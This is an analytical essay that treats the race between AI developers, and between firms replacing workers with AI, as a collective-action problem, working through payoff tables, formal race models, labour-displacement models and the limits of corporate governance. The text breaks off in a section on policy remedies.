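# Competitive pressure in AI as a collective-action problem, and what corporate governance can do about it

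## What a collective-action failure is, and who decides in an AI company

Companies that build artificial intelligence compete to release the most capable models, and companies that use it compete to cut costs and win customers with it. Executives in both groups often say they would move more slowly if their rivals did too. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three leading American developers, all called for slower progress. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations that month, Connor Martin described their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had used the same label in July, when more than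 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

Calling competitive pressure in AI a collective-action failure is a claim about incentives, and it may be wrong. If it is right, better management of any one company will not remove the pressure. Otherwise, corporate governance (the rules and bodies that decide who controls a company, whom it must serve and who checks its managers) may be able to do more, or the solution may come from legislators.

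The pressure also arises in two different settings, among AI developers and among adopting firms. An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The handful of developers race on capability, and the loss they might share is a disaster that harms them all. An adopting firm is an ordinary company that uses AI in its own work, sometimes to replace staff. Many thousands of these firms race to automate, and the loss they might share is economic, since workers without wages buy less. Oye (1985) notes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on relations between states, that cooperation becomes harder as the number of parties grows. Five developers could conceivably agree on a promise that would be unworkable among all employers of customer-service staff.

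### Three situations that look alike

A collective-action failure occurs when each party makes its best individual choice and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the idea to AI companies. One company cuts back its safety work to gain time, the others do the same to keep up, and all end up in about the same competitive position as before, but with riskier products. The paper deliberately loosens an older definition, which Jon Elster derived from Thomas Schelling. Under the older definition, cooperating must be the worse choice for each party regardless of what the others do. The paper requires only that cooperating looks worse given what each company expects of the others. The two conditions describe different games, which have different remedies.

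In the tables below, companies A and B each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, but their ranking determines the type of game.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Information does not help, because A would race even with proof that B had stopped. An enforced penalty of more than 1 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other company does, and both companies would gain because they would get 3 instead of 2. Companies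 in a true prisoner's dilemma thus have a reason to ask for rules that bind themselves.

Repeated interaction can partly replace an enforcer. Askell and colleagues point out that when the same companies deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation reduces the gain from not cooperating. But this requires each company to see what the others are doing soon enough to respond.

**Assurance game**

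| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the lone racer's payoff has changed, from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a rushed model risks a disaster that would also destroy the racer's own business. Joint restraint and a joint race are now both stable. Political scientists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who catch a stag if they stay together, though a hunter who doubts the others goes after a rabbit. A's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B's restraint. Restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. Credible verification can raise p above that point without any penalty for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by 1 at every value of p.

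Askell and colleagues set up the problem this way and derived five conditions that favour cooperation. The first is greater trust, meaning a higher p. The other four are a larger reward for joint restraint, a smaller loss for a company that restrains alone, a smaller prize for one that races alone, and a worse outcome when everybody races.

The case for racing depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper mainly about states, starts with a prisoner's dilemma and then lowers that payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, because arriving first may not bring lasting dominance. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even at 3, racing does as well as restraint if the other side holds back, and better if the other side races. The payoff would have to fall slightly below 3 to give a state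 that trusted its rival a positive reason to hold back. Formal models of the race also show that payoffs matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that racing, pacing or either can be stable, depending on the level of disaster risk and the profits at stake.

**Externality only**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| A races | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |

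An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Racing is dominant here too, but the companies finish with 4 each, more than the 3 they would get from joint restraint, so from their point of view nothing has failed. The public bears the harm, which the table leaves out. If that harm is greater than 2, the companies' combined gain, society as a whole loses. An agreement between A and B would not help, because neither wants one, and verification would only confirm that both are racing. The remedy is regulation from outside. A charge of more than 2 on each company that races would lead both to choose restraint, but they would probably fight it because their payoffs would fall from 4 to 3.

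Game theorists call this structure Deadlock. Oye passes on a colleague's advice to "think Deadlock" when cooperation breaks down, before asking why the parties missed a common interest, because they may not have had one. Askell and colleagues similarly treat harm to outsiders as a collective-action problem for producers only if the outcome is also bad for the producers. A collective-action problem among producers can also benefit outsiders, as when a price war hurts companies but helps their customers.

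Whether a race is a collective-action failure depends on how much of the harm falls on the companies themselves. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each in a single round and two safe players earn 1 each, which makes the round a Deadlock. Unsafe play also increases a player's own risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Racing is therefore worse for both players once the risk passes about 13 per cent.

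The accounts by Axios and Martin don't settle whether the AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Both accounts imply that joint restraint would be better than a joint race and that a company would lose by slowing down alone, which is true in either game. They leave open whether a company would still race if it were sure its rivals would hold back. Martin's own word, "assurance", fits the assurance game rather better than the label he chose.

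The parties need not all be in the same position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states and finds conditions under which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race. Among developers, one such laggard could be enough to make an agreement fail.

In *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) define collective action more broadly, as any case in which the actions of two or more agents combine to produce a result. De Neufville (2021) explains in a summary under the same title that their main distinction is between cases where individual and group interests mostly converge, such as agreeing on a common AI platform, and cases where they diverge, such as a competitive race. They also ask whether the good at stake is excludable (a supplier can restrict it to particular users) or rivalrous (one party's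 use leaves less for others), and whether the result depends on the effort of one actor or many.

Under this classification, safety from an AI disaster is neither excludable nor rivalrous. A developer that slows down during a race therefore protects its competitors too, but it alone loses market share. And if the level of danger depends on the most advanced model, restraint by four developers out of five achieves little. De Neufville names government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community as the main types of solution, and thinks no single type covers every case. All three act on the group, and the list does not include governance inside a single company.

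### Four questions for the evidence

The tables differ at a few points, and evidence about companies can be brought to bear on each of them.

1. Do the decision-makers prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race?
2. Would they race if the others held back?
3. Is the joint result worse for the companies themselves, or only for other people?
4. Can anyone check a promise of restraint, and enforce it?

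Answering yes to the second question suggests a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, and the third question distinguishes between them. Answering yes to the first and no to the second suggests an assurance game. The fourth question is more about the remedy than the diagnosis, because checking may be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs enforcement.

The first and third questions differ because the people who make a company's decisions may want something its owners do not. This allows two rival explanations of the rush, neither of which requires a collective-action failure between companies.

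Managers may act against the interests of a company's owners. A chief executive whose pay or reputation depends on being first may race even when shareholders, who would bear the losses from a disaster, would rather wait. Economists call this an agency problem, and Askell and colleagues list poor corporate governance among the reasons companies make bad decisions about risk. A stronger board can fix this problem regardless of what rivals do.

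Leaders may also sincerely think that their own company should win. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He is concerned more with governments than with domestic rivals, but the reasoning extends to any competitor a leader trusts less than himself. Suppose a leader in the assurance game values being ahead alone at 1 more than the shareholders do. The leader's payoff from racing alone rises from 2.5 to 3.5, while joint restraint is still worth 3, so the leader would prefer to race even with proof that the rival had stopped. The leader now faces a prisoner's dilemma, while the shareholders still face an assurance game.

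### Who decides in a company

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, and some major transactions need their consent, but they do not run it. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the state code's *Directors and Officers* puts the business under the management or direction of the board unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law. The board hires and fires the chief executive, who with other managers makes most of the choices that determine how fast the company moves, such as when to begin training a model, how long to test it, and how many staff to replace. Directors learn about those choices largely from managers.

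Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. But Delaware's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, as long as a majority of them had no conflicting interest. The rule would very probably protect a board that held back a model for six months because it feared a disastrous accident, so an executive who blames fiduciary duty for the race overstates what the duty requires.

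The duty does limit the reasons a board can act on. Directors must consider which legal and ethical course will be best for stockholders, so an ordinary board can slow the company down for stockholders' long-term benefit, but its legal position is weaker if it does so only to benefit the public. Directors also may not break the law for profit, so a statutory limit on racing would bind a loyal board immediately.

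Boards of companies that adopt AI face a similar duty. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cites Ireland's Companies Act 2014, argues that directors should weigh the opportunities and risks of AI, and that a company could lose its competitive advantage if they fail to reposition it. The paper does not treat rapid adoption as a legal requirement.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholder returns against a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must also weigh the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware court ruled it could not hold such directors to the price-maximising standard that ordinary boards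 face in a sale of control.

This corporate form permits restraint more than it compels it. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. They owe no duty to the outside beneficiaries, who cannot sue. Only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a company worth a trillion dollars, a stock-market listing therefore lowers the minimum holding from $20 billion to $2 million.

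None of these governance mechanisms control the company's rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose board has no conflicts of interest and is perfectly loyal to shareholders still races, because its shareholders do better that way whatever the rival does. If the directors instead put the public first and restrain only their own company, its payoff drops from 2 to 1, the rival's rises from 2 to 4, and the race continues at the rival's pace.

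A single company's governance can do more in an assurance game, if outsiders can see it working. Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and calls this the key step in making slowdown promises verifiable. Such access could raise a rival's estimate of p. A private board resolution, which the same directors could reverse at their next meeting, gives a rival very little reason to raise its estimate above two-thirds.

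## Mathematical models of a race between AI developers

Unlike a payoff table, which takes the payoffs as given, a formal model derives them from assumptions about how developers compete and where the danger comes from, so readers can check which assumption produces the race.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, wrote an early model that later economists still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

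- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

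Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety precautions, s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions then affect the risk of disaster. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, a team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The team stops lowering s when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(2e). For n teams, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

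This is a collective-action failure. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both teams took full precautions. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a team certain that its rival would take full precautions would still do best by cutting its own to about 0.82, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. With these numbers, the race therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma more than an assurance game.

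Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
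| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes winning worth more. Extra teams also strengthen each team's incentive to cut corners, though the reason is less obvious. One of five equal teams would win only one time in five without cutting corners, so doing so endangers a win it would have had anyway less often than if there were fewer teams, but raises its chance of winning by just as much.

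Knowledge of capabilities adds danger in two ways. First, a team that knows it is weak knows that taking risks is its best hope of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that participants similarly chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Second, when all capabilities are public, a close runner-up adds danger because the leader must limit its precautions to stay ahead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and takes precautions s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ, and it will do so if its payoff from winning at that level exceeds s(1 − e), its payoff from losing. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its precautions are at most Δ/e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 limits the leader's precautions to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

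There are exceptions to both patterns. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

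### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

In this model, nobody outside the race rewards developers for taking precautions. Customers, courts and regulators do in most industries, but Askell and colleagues give reasons why all three may reward precautions less in AI.

Customers can pay extra only for safety they can recognise, and a buyer can't inspect a complex AI model any more than an airline passenger can inspect the flight software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to judge safety if a failure may be irreversible. Developers also have trouble judging safety because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident company may spend too little on it in good faith.

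Many of the people harmed will not be customers. A court system buys a tool for assessing defendants before trial, for example, but the defendants are harmed if it is biased. Victims can sue in principle, but some harms are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and others could exceed the value of everything the company owns. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a developer can move to another country to avoid their rules. If capabilities jumped suddenly, a company might gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts had time to react.

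Askell and colleagues think stronger incentives of this kind are the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Where such incentives are weak, developers have to rely more on cooperation with each other. Four of the paper's five factors that affect cooperation change one of a company's payoffs, while the fifth, trust, changes how likely the company thinks its rival is to show restraint. In the earlier assurance game, for example, company A shows restraint when it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 67 per cent.

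| Factor | What changes for A | Example | Trust A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | No payoff; A's estimate of B rises | 60% to 70% | 67%, which A now has |
| Shared upside | Payoff when both restrain | 3 to 3.5 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Payoff when A restrains alone | 1 to 1.5 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Payoff when A races alone | 2.5 to 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Payoff when both race | 2 to 1.5 | 50% |

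In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone pays 4, none of these changes is enough to stop A from racing.

Customers, courts and regulators affect the same payoffs. Customers who pay more for safe products raise A's payoff from restraint whether or not B races, and fines lower A's payoff from racing in both cases. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If A sees that B now faces a fine for racing, A has better grounds to expect restraint from B, and so more reason to restrain itself. Distrust can also build this way, as each company's suspicion confirms the other's.

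### Developers that copy the winners

Companies may imitate whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best reply to a rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more. A developer can work safely in every round, work safely in none, or start safely and then copy its rival's last move.

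Safe work costs more and takes longer than unsafe work. A safe developer works at speed 1 and an unsafe one at speed v > 1. The first to complete a set number of rounds wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability q.

In a short race, the prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, and the outcome depends on two thresholds for q, the probability that an unsafe developer loses the prize. Two unsafe developers collect the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, so unsafe work is better for the pair if q is below 1 − 1/v. Unsafe work can spread by imitation at higher values of q. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer takes half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Before allowing for speed and risk, unsafe work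 therefore earns three times as much on average, and it spreads if q is below 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

When the risk is below 33 per cent, unsafe work spreads and the developers are better off for it, which makes the game a Deadlock. Above 78 per cent, safe work spreads. In between, unsafe work takes over although all the developers would do better if all were safe. This middle range is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent and an assurance game above that. For example, counting only the prize, if two safe developers would get 1 each, a lone unsafe developer expects 1.2 at a risk of 60 per cent and 0.9 at a risk of 70 per cent.

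In a short race with more than two developers, the middle zone expands upward until the safe zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the distant prize, and the safe and copying strategies do much better.

Regulation does harm in the low-risk zone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this series of models, describes how sanctions on all unsafe work suppress beneficial innovation there, even though the same sanctions help in the middle zone. A regulator would need to know the risk in advance to tell the zones apart. But "social welfare" in these models is the average payoff of the developers. Even in the version where a setback affects more than the developer who has it, Han and colleagues spread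 it only among the participants in the race. Because the models leave out harm to anyone outside the industry, the finding applies to small risks that fall on the developers and is a weak argument against regulating a risk to the public.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a remedy that doesn't require a regulator to know the risk. Before a race, two developers may promise each other to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. A developer that promises and then cheats faces a sanction that slows it down, but there is no sanction for openly refusing to promise.

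At low risk, developers that refuse to sign and work unsafely come to dominate, so the sanctions no longer suppress useful innovation. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to promise to work safely, keep the promise, punish those who break it, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign. Working unsafely against non-signers matters as much as the punishment, because it prevents them from gaining a speed advantage by staying out.

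How well the promises work depends on the sanctions. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that sign in bad faith survive in the simulations. Punishment by an outside institution, which doesn't slow the other developer, gives results similar to punishment by peers. Either way, someone must be able to slow down the company that cheats. Han and colleagues suggest doing this through legal contracts or damage to the cheat's public reputation, but their simulations include neither.

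### How large each pressure is

Three models from 2026 examine in more detail why developers race and how much each cause contributes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

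Extra resources for each company always bring the technology sooner. If the number of companies is below the critical number, the extra resources also make the technology safer, because companies spend part of them on safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make the technology less safe in an industry with few companies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two pressures that earlier models combine: the contest for commercial leadership, and an externality that arises because each developer counts only the part of the danger that threatens its own business. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more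 capable.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept the delay. If the developers follow a shared rule that maximises their joint payoff, the required reduction is 0.25 per cent, which is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. If three developers race, it is about 8.3 per cent. This consists of the same 0.25, another 0.5 because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because of the contest.

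| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, speed half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three developers, speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
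| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The absolute figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that three developers will spend 50 per cent on capability, which builds a strong contest into the results. The split between the two pressures also depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 per cent if the externality is removed first. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, these figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent, and the externality is the larger cause when the two orders are averaged.

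Restraint by one developer helps only slightly more here than in a simple prisoner's dilemma. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their spending on capability from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the prize. When it is small relative to the rest of the business, they respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

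The third model, by Fudenberg and Koh, has no finishing line. Two companies earn profits continuously, and each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Once the more advanced company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Each company can see how fast the other is advancing and can change its own speed at any time.

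At low risk, the companies race and both earn more than they would by pacing, which is another Deadlock. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, but both companies prefer pacing, as in an assurance game. At high risk, a permanent race is no longer stable because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Faster safety research lowers the two risk thresholds that separate these cases, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

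The result changes if a company can hide its newest models for a time. In the intermediate range, pacing then lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. Otherwise, the company can build a lead before its rival reacts.

Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but their model assumes that teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. Learning that a rival is close behind then only gives the leader a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see a rival do, so each can make its own restraint conditional on the other's. This assumption is more realistic for actual developers, which release models every few months and constantly revise their plans.

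### If second place pays, or safety sells

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explicitly assumes, as is common, that the race is strictly winner-takes-all and that safety work always slows a developer down (an "alignment tax"). Neither assumption is certain. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants to a market can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final prize.

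Roussel and colleagues let the winner's advantage, W, vary from 0 to 1. In their model, a country that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. Enmity has the same mathematical role in Armstrong and colleagues' model as W has here, so their formulas also give the risk when the loser gets something. With two teams, µ = 2 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent if the loser gets nothing, 23 per cent if it gets half as much as the winner, and 5 per cent if it gets nine-tenths as much.

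The evolutionary models depend even more on the assumption of a single prize. In them, an unsafe developer that works only 1 per cent faster than a safe rival takes everything, and unsafe work then spreads at any risk below 67 per cent. Han and colleagues do not consider what would happen if the slower developer kept a quarter of the prize. At v = 1.5, safe work would then take over at a risk of 60 per cent instead of 78 per cent. Developers would still be better off if they all worked safely at any risk above 33 per cent, so the range of risks in which unsafe work spreads against their shared interest would shrink by about two-fifths.

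The externality between developers remains even if finishing first earns nothing extra. In Gan's main case, developers with no contest to win still run a 12 per cent risk, twice the 6 per cent they would accept under a common rule. But that is far below 75 per cent, so the most alarming results depend on a large reward for speed.

If customers paid a company a premium for restraint, whatever its rival did, the premium would work like a penalty for racing. It would have to exceed 1 to have any effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but a smaller premium would help in an assurance game. With the payoffs used for the five factors, a premium of 0.5 lowers the trust a company needs from 67 to 33 per cent. Whether safety does attract customers and staff has to be judged from the record of actual companies.

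Even a large premium for safety would not remove the externality that falls on the public. Customers pay for protection they can see and benefit from, such as a model that doesn't leak their data, but have less reason to pay for a lower risk to strangers. Developers may also use better safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if nobody changed pace. But racing developers put more computing power into capability, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

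If precautions made development faster, the problem would mostly disappear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team would choose full safety if precautions added to its score. Work that makes a model follow instructions reliably may well speed up development, but months of testing for a rare disaster before release are less likely to.

All of these models also treat a company as a single decision-maker. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. They regard a company driven only by profit as close to the worst case, because other motives, such as wanting to benefit people, will rarely discourage responsible development. This is too optimistic about leaders who sincerely believe that their own company should win, which is a form of enmity. With two teams, µ = 1 and neither team knowing its own or its rival's capability, leaders with an enmity of 1 choose a safety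 level of 0.5. Their shareholders would want full precautions if they had an enmity of 0.5. So would an investor with equal stakes in both companies, who would not mind which won.

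## A model of firms that replace workers with AI, and the labour data

Firms that adopt AI are not racing to a finishing line and do not face a shared catastrophe. *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Anna Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, who nevertheless calls the employers' position "pretty much a prisoner's dilemma". Tavis argues that an employer who freezes AI deployment alone is surrendering, and that only a government can regulate everyone at once. But holding back alone is costly in any competitive market when a cheaper method appears, and cheaper production does not usually leave all the firms worse off.

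*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) sets out a model in which replacing workers with AI creates a collective-action problem for firms, because the workers they replace are also their customers.

### How the trap works

In the model, N identical firms sell the same product. Each has a fixed number of tasks, with one worker per task, and chooses the fraction α of those tasks to hand over to AI. The example below uses the paper's illustrative values, with ten firms.

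| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI per task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the sector's product | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers replace, through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| l = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the sector loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| k | Integration friction, or how quickly tasks get harder to automate | 1 |

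A displaced worker loses a wage of 1 and replaces 0.3 of it. The worker would have spent half of the missing 0.7 on the sector's product, so the sector loses 0.35 in sales. The ten firms share that loss equally because they all sell at the same market price. The firm that cut the job keeps the whole saving of 0.7 but loses only 0.035 in sales.

Firms automate their easiest tasks first, and the friction cost of the next task is kα. A firm stops when that cost equals its saving minus its own share of the lost sales, which gives α = (s − l/N)/k, or 66.5 per cent of tasks. If the ten firms chose a single rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count all the lost sales, and the rate would be (s − l)/k, or 35 per cent. (Both rates are limited to between 0 and 1.) Compared with no automation, each firm gains about 0.061 of a wage per task at 35 per cent and about 0.012 at 66.5 per cent.

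One firm's gain per task depends on its own choice and on that of its nine rivals:

| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| Firm automates 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The higher rate earns the firm 0.050 more in both columns, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by an amount it cannot change and do not affect the return on its own next task. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy. Foresight does not help, because the model already assumes that every firm foresees exactly how layoffs will reduce spending. Promises between rivals do not help either.

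A board that chose an automation rate of 35 per cent on its own would cost its firm 0.050 per task. Its nine rivals would gain a combined 0.099 from the extra spending, and the average automation rate would fall only from 66.5 to about 63 per cent.

A monopolist would automate 35 per cent of tasks, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. An investor with equal stakes in all ten firms would want them to automate the same share. Two competing firms would automate 52.5 per cent, five would automate 63 per cent, and a very large number would automate 70 per cent, which with these values eliminates the entire gain from automation. The model therefore predicts more excess automation in fragmented industries than in those with a few dominant companies.

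### When only the workers lose

Workers and owners both do better at 35 per cent automation, the firms' joint optimum, than at 66.5 per cent, the racing rate, so the excess is a waste rather than a transfer between them. Below 35 per cent, less automation helps workers but lowers profits. Workers' income falls by about a quarter at the joint optimum, compared with almost half at the racing rate, so an agreement that served the firms perfectly would still leave workers with a large loss. A planner who gave workers' income half as much weight as profits would allow no automation in this example.

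The firms' shared interest in restraint also depends on AI being fairly difficult to install. As k falls from 1, the gap between the firms' automation rate and their joint optimum widens at first. At k = 0.665, firms automate everything, while the joint optimum is 53 per cent. Once k falls to 0.35, the joint optimum is also 100 per cent. The game is then a Deadlock, in which the firms have no reason to want restraint even though workers lose 70 per cent of their income.

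Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a market without friction as a prisoner's dilemma, but it is one only if the saving per task is smaller than the lost sales. With the example's values, this means AI would have to cost more than 65 per cent of a wage. If AI is cheap and easy to install, the firms gain from the race and only the workers lose.

This qualifies the paper's conclusion that better AI makes the trap worse. In the paper's model, better AI lets an automated task produce more than a human one, so each firm expects to take sales from its rivals by automating faster. When all the firms do this, none gains market share, but they automate even further beyond the joint optimum. If AI also becomes easier to install, it could eventually narrow the gap between actual automation and that optimum.

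### Six policies

The paper judges six policies by whether each makes a firm take account of the sales its rivals lose. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example.

| Policy | Average automation | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles income replacement to 60% | 68% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
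| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Binding agreement among nine of the ten firms | 41.3% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.315 of a wage per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining narrows the gap mostly by raising the jointly optimal level of automation, because automation does less damage when displaced workers find new jobs. If the new jobs replaced all their lost income, the gap would close. If the new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little, since each firm would receive only a tenth of the workers' extra spending.

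A universal basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales however much the firm automates, so it does not change the firm's most profitable rate of automation. It could widen the gap if higher profits attracted more firms to the market. A payment only to displaced workers would work like retraining. A proportional tax on profits also leaves the firm's choice unchanged, because the same rate of automation maximises profit before and after the tax.

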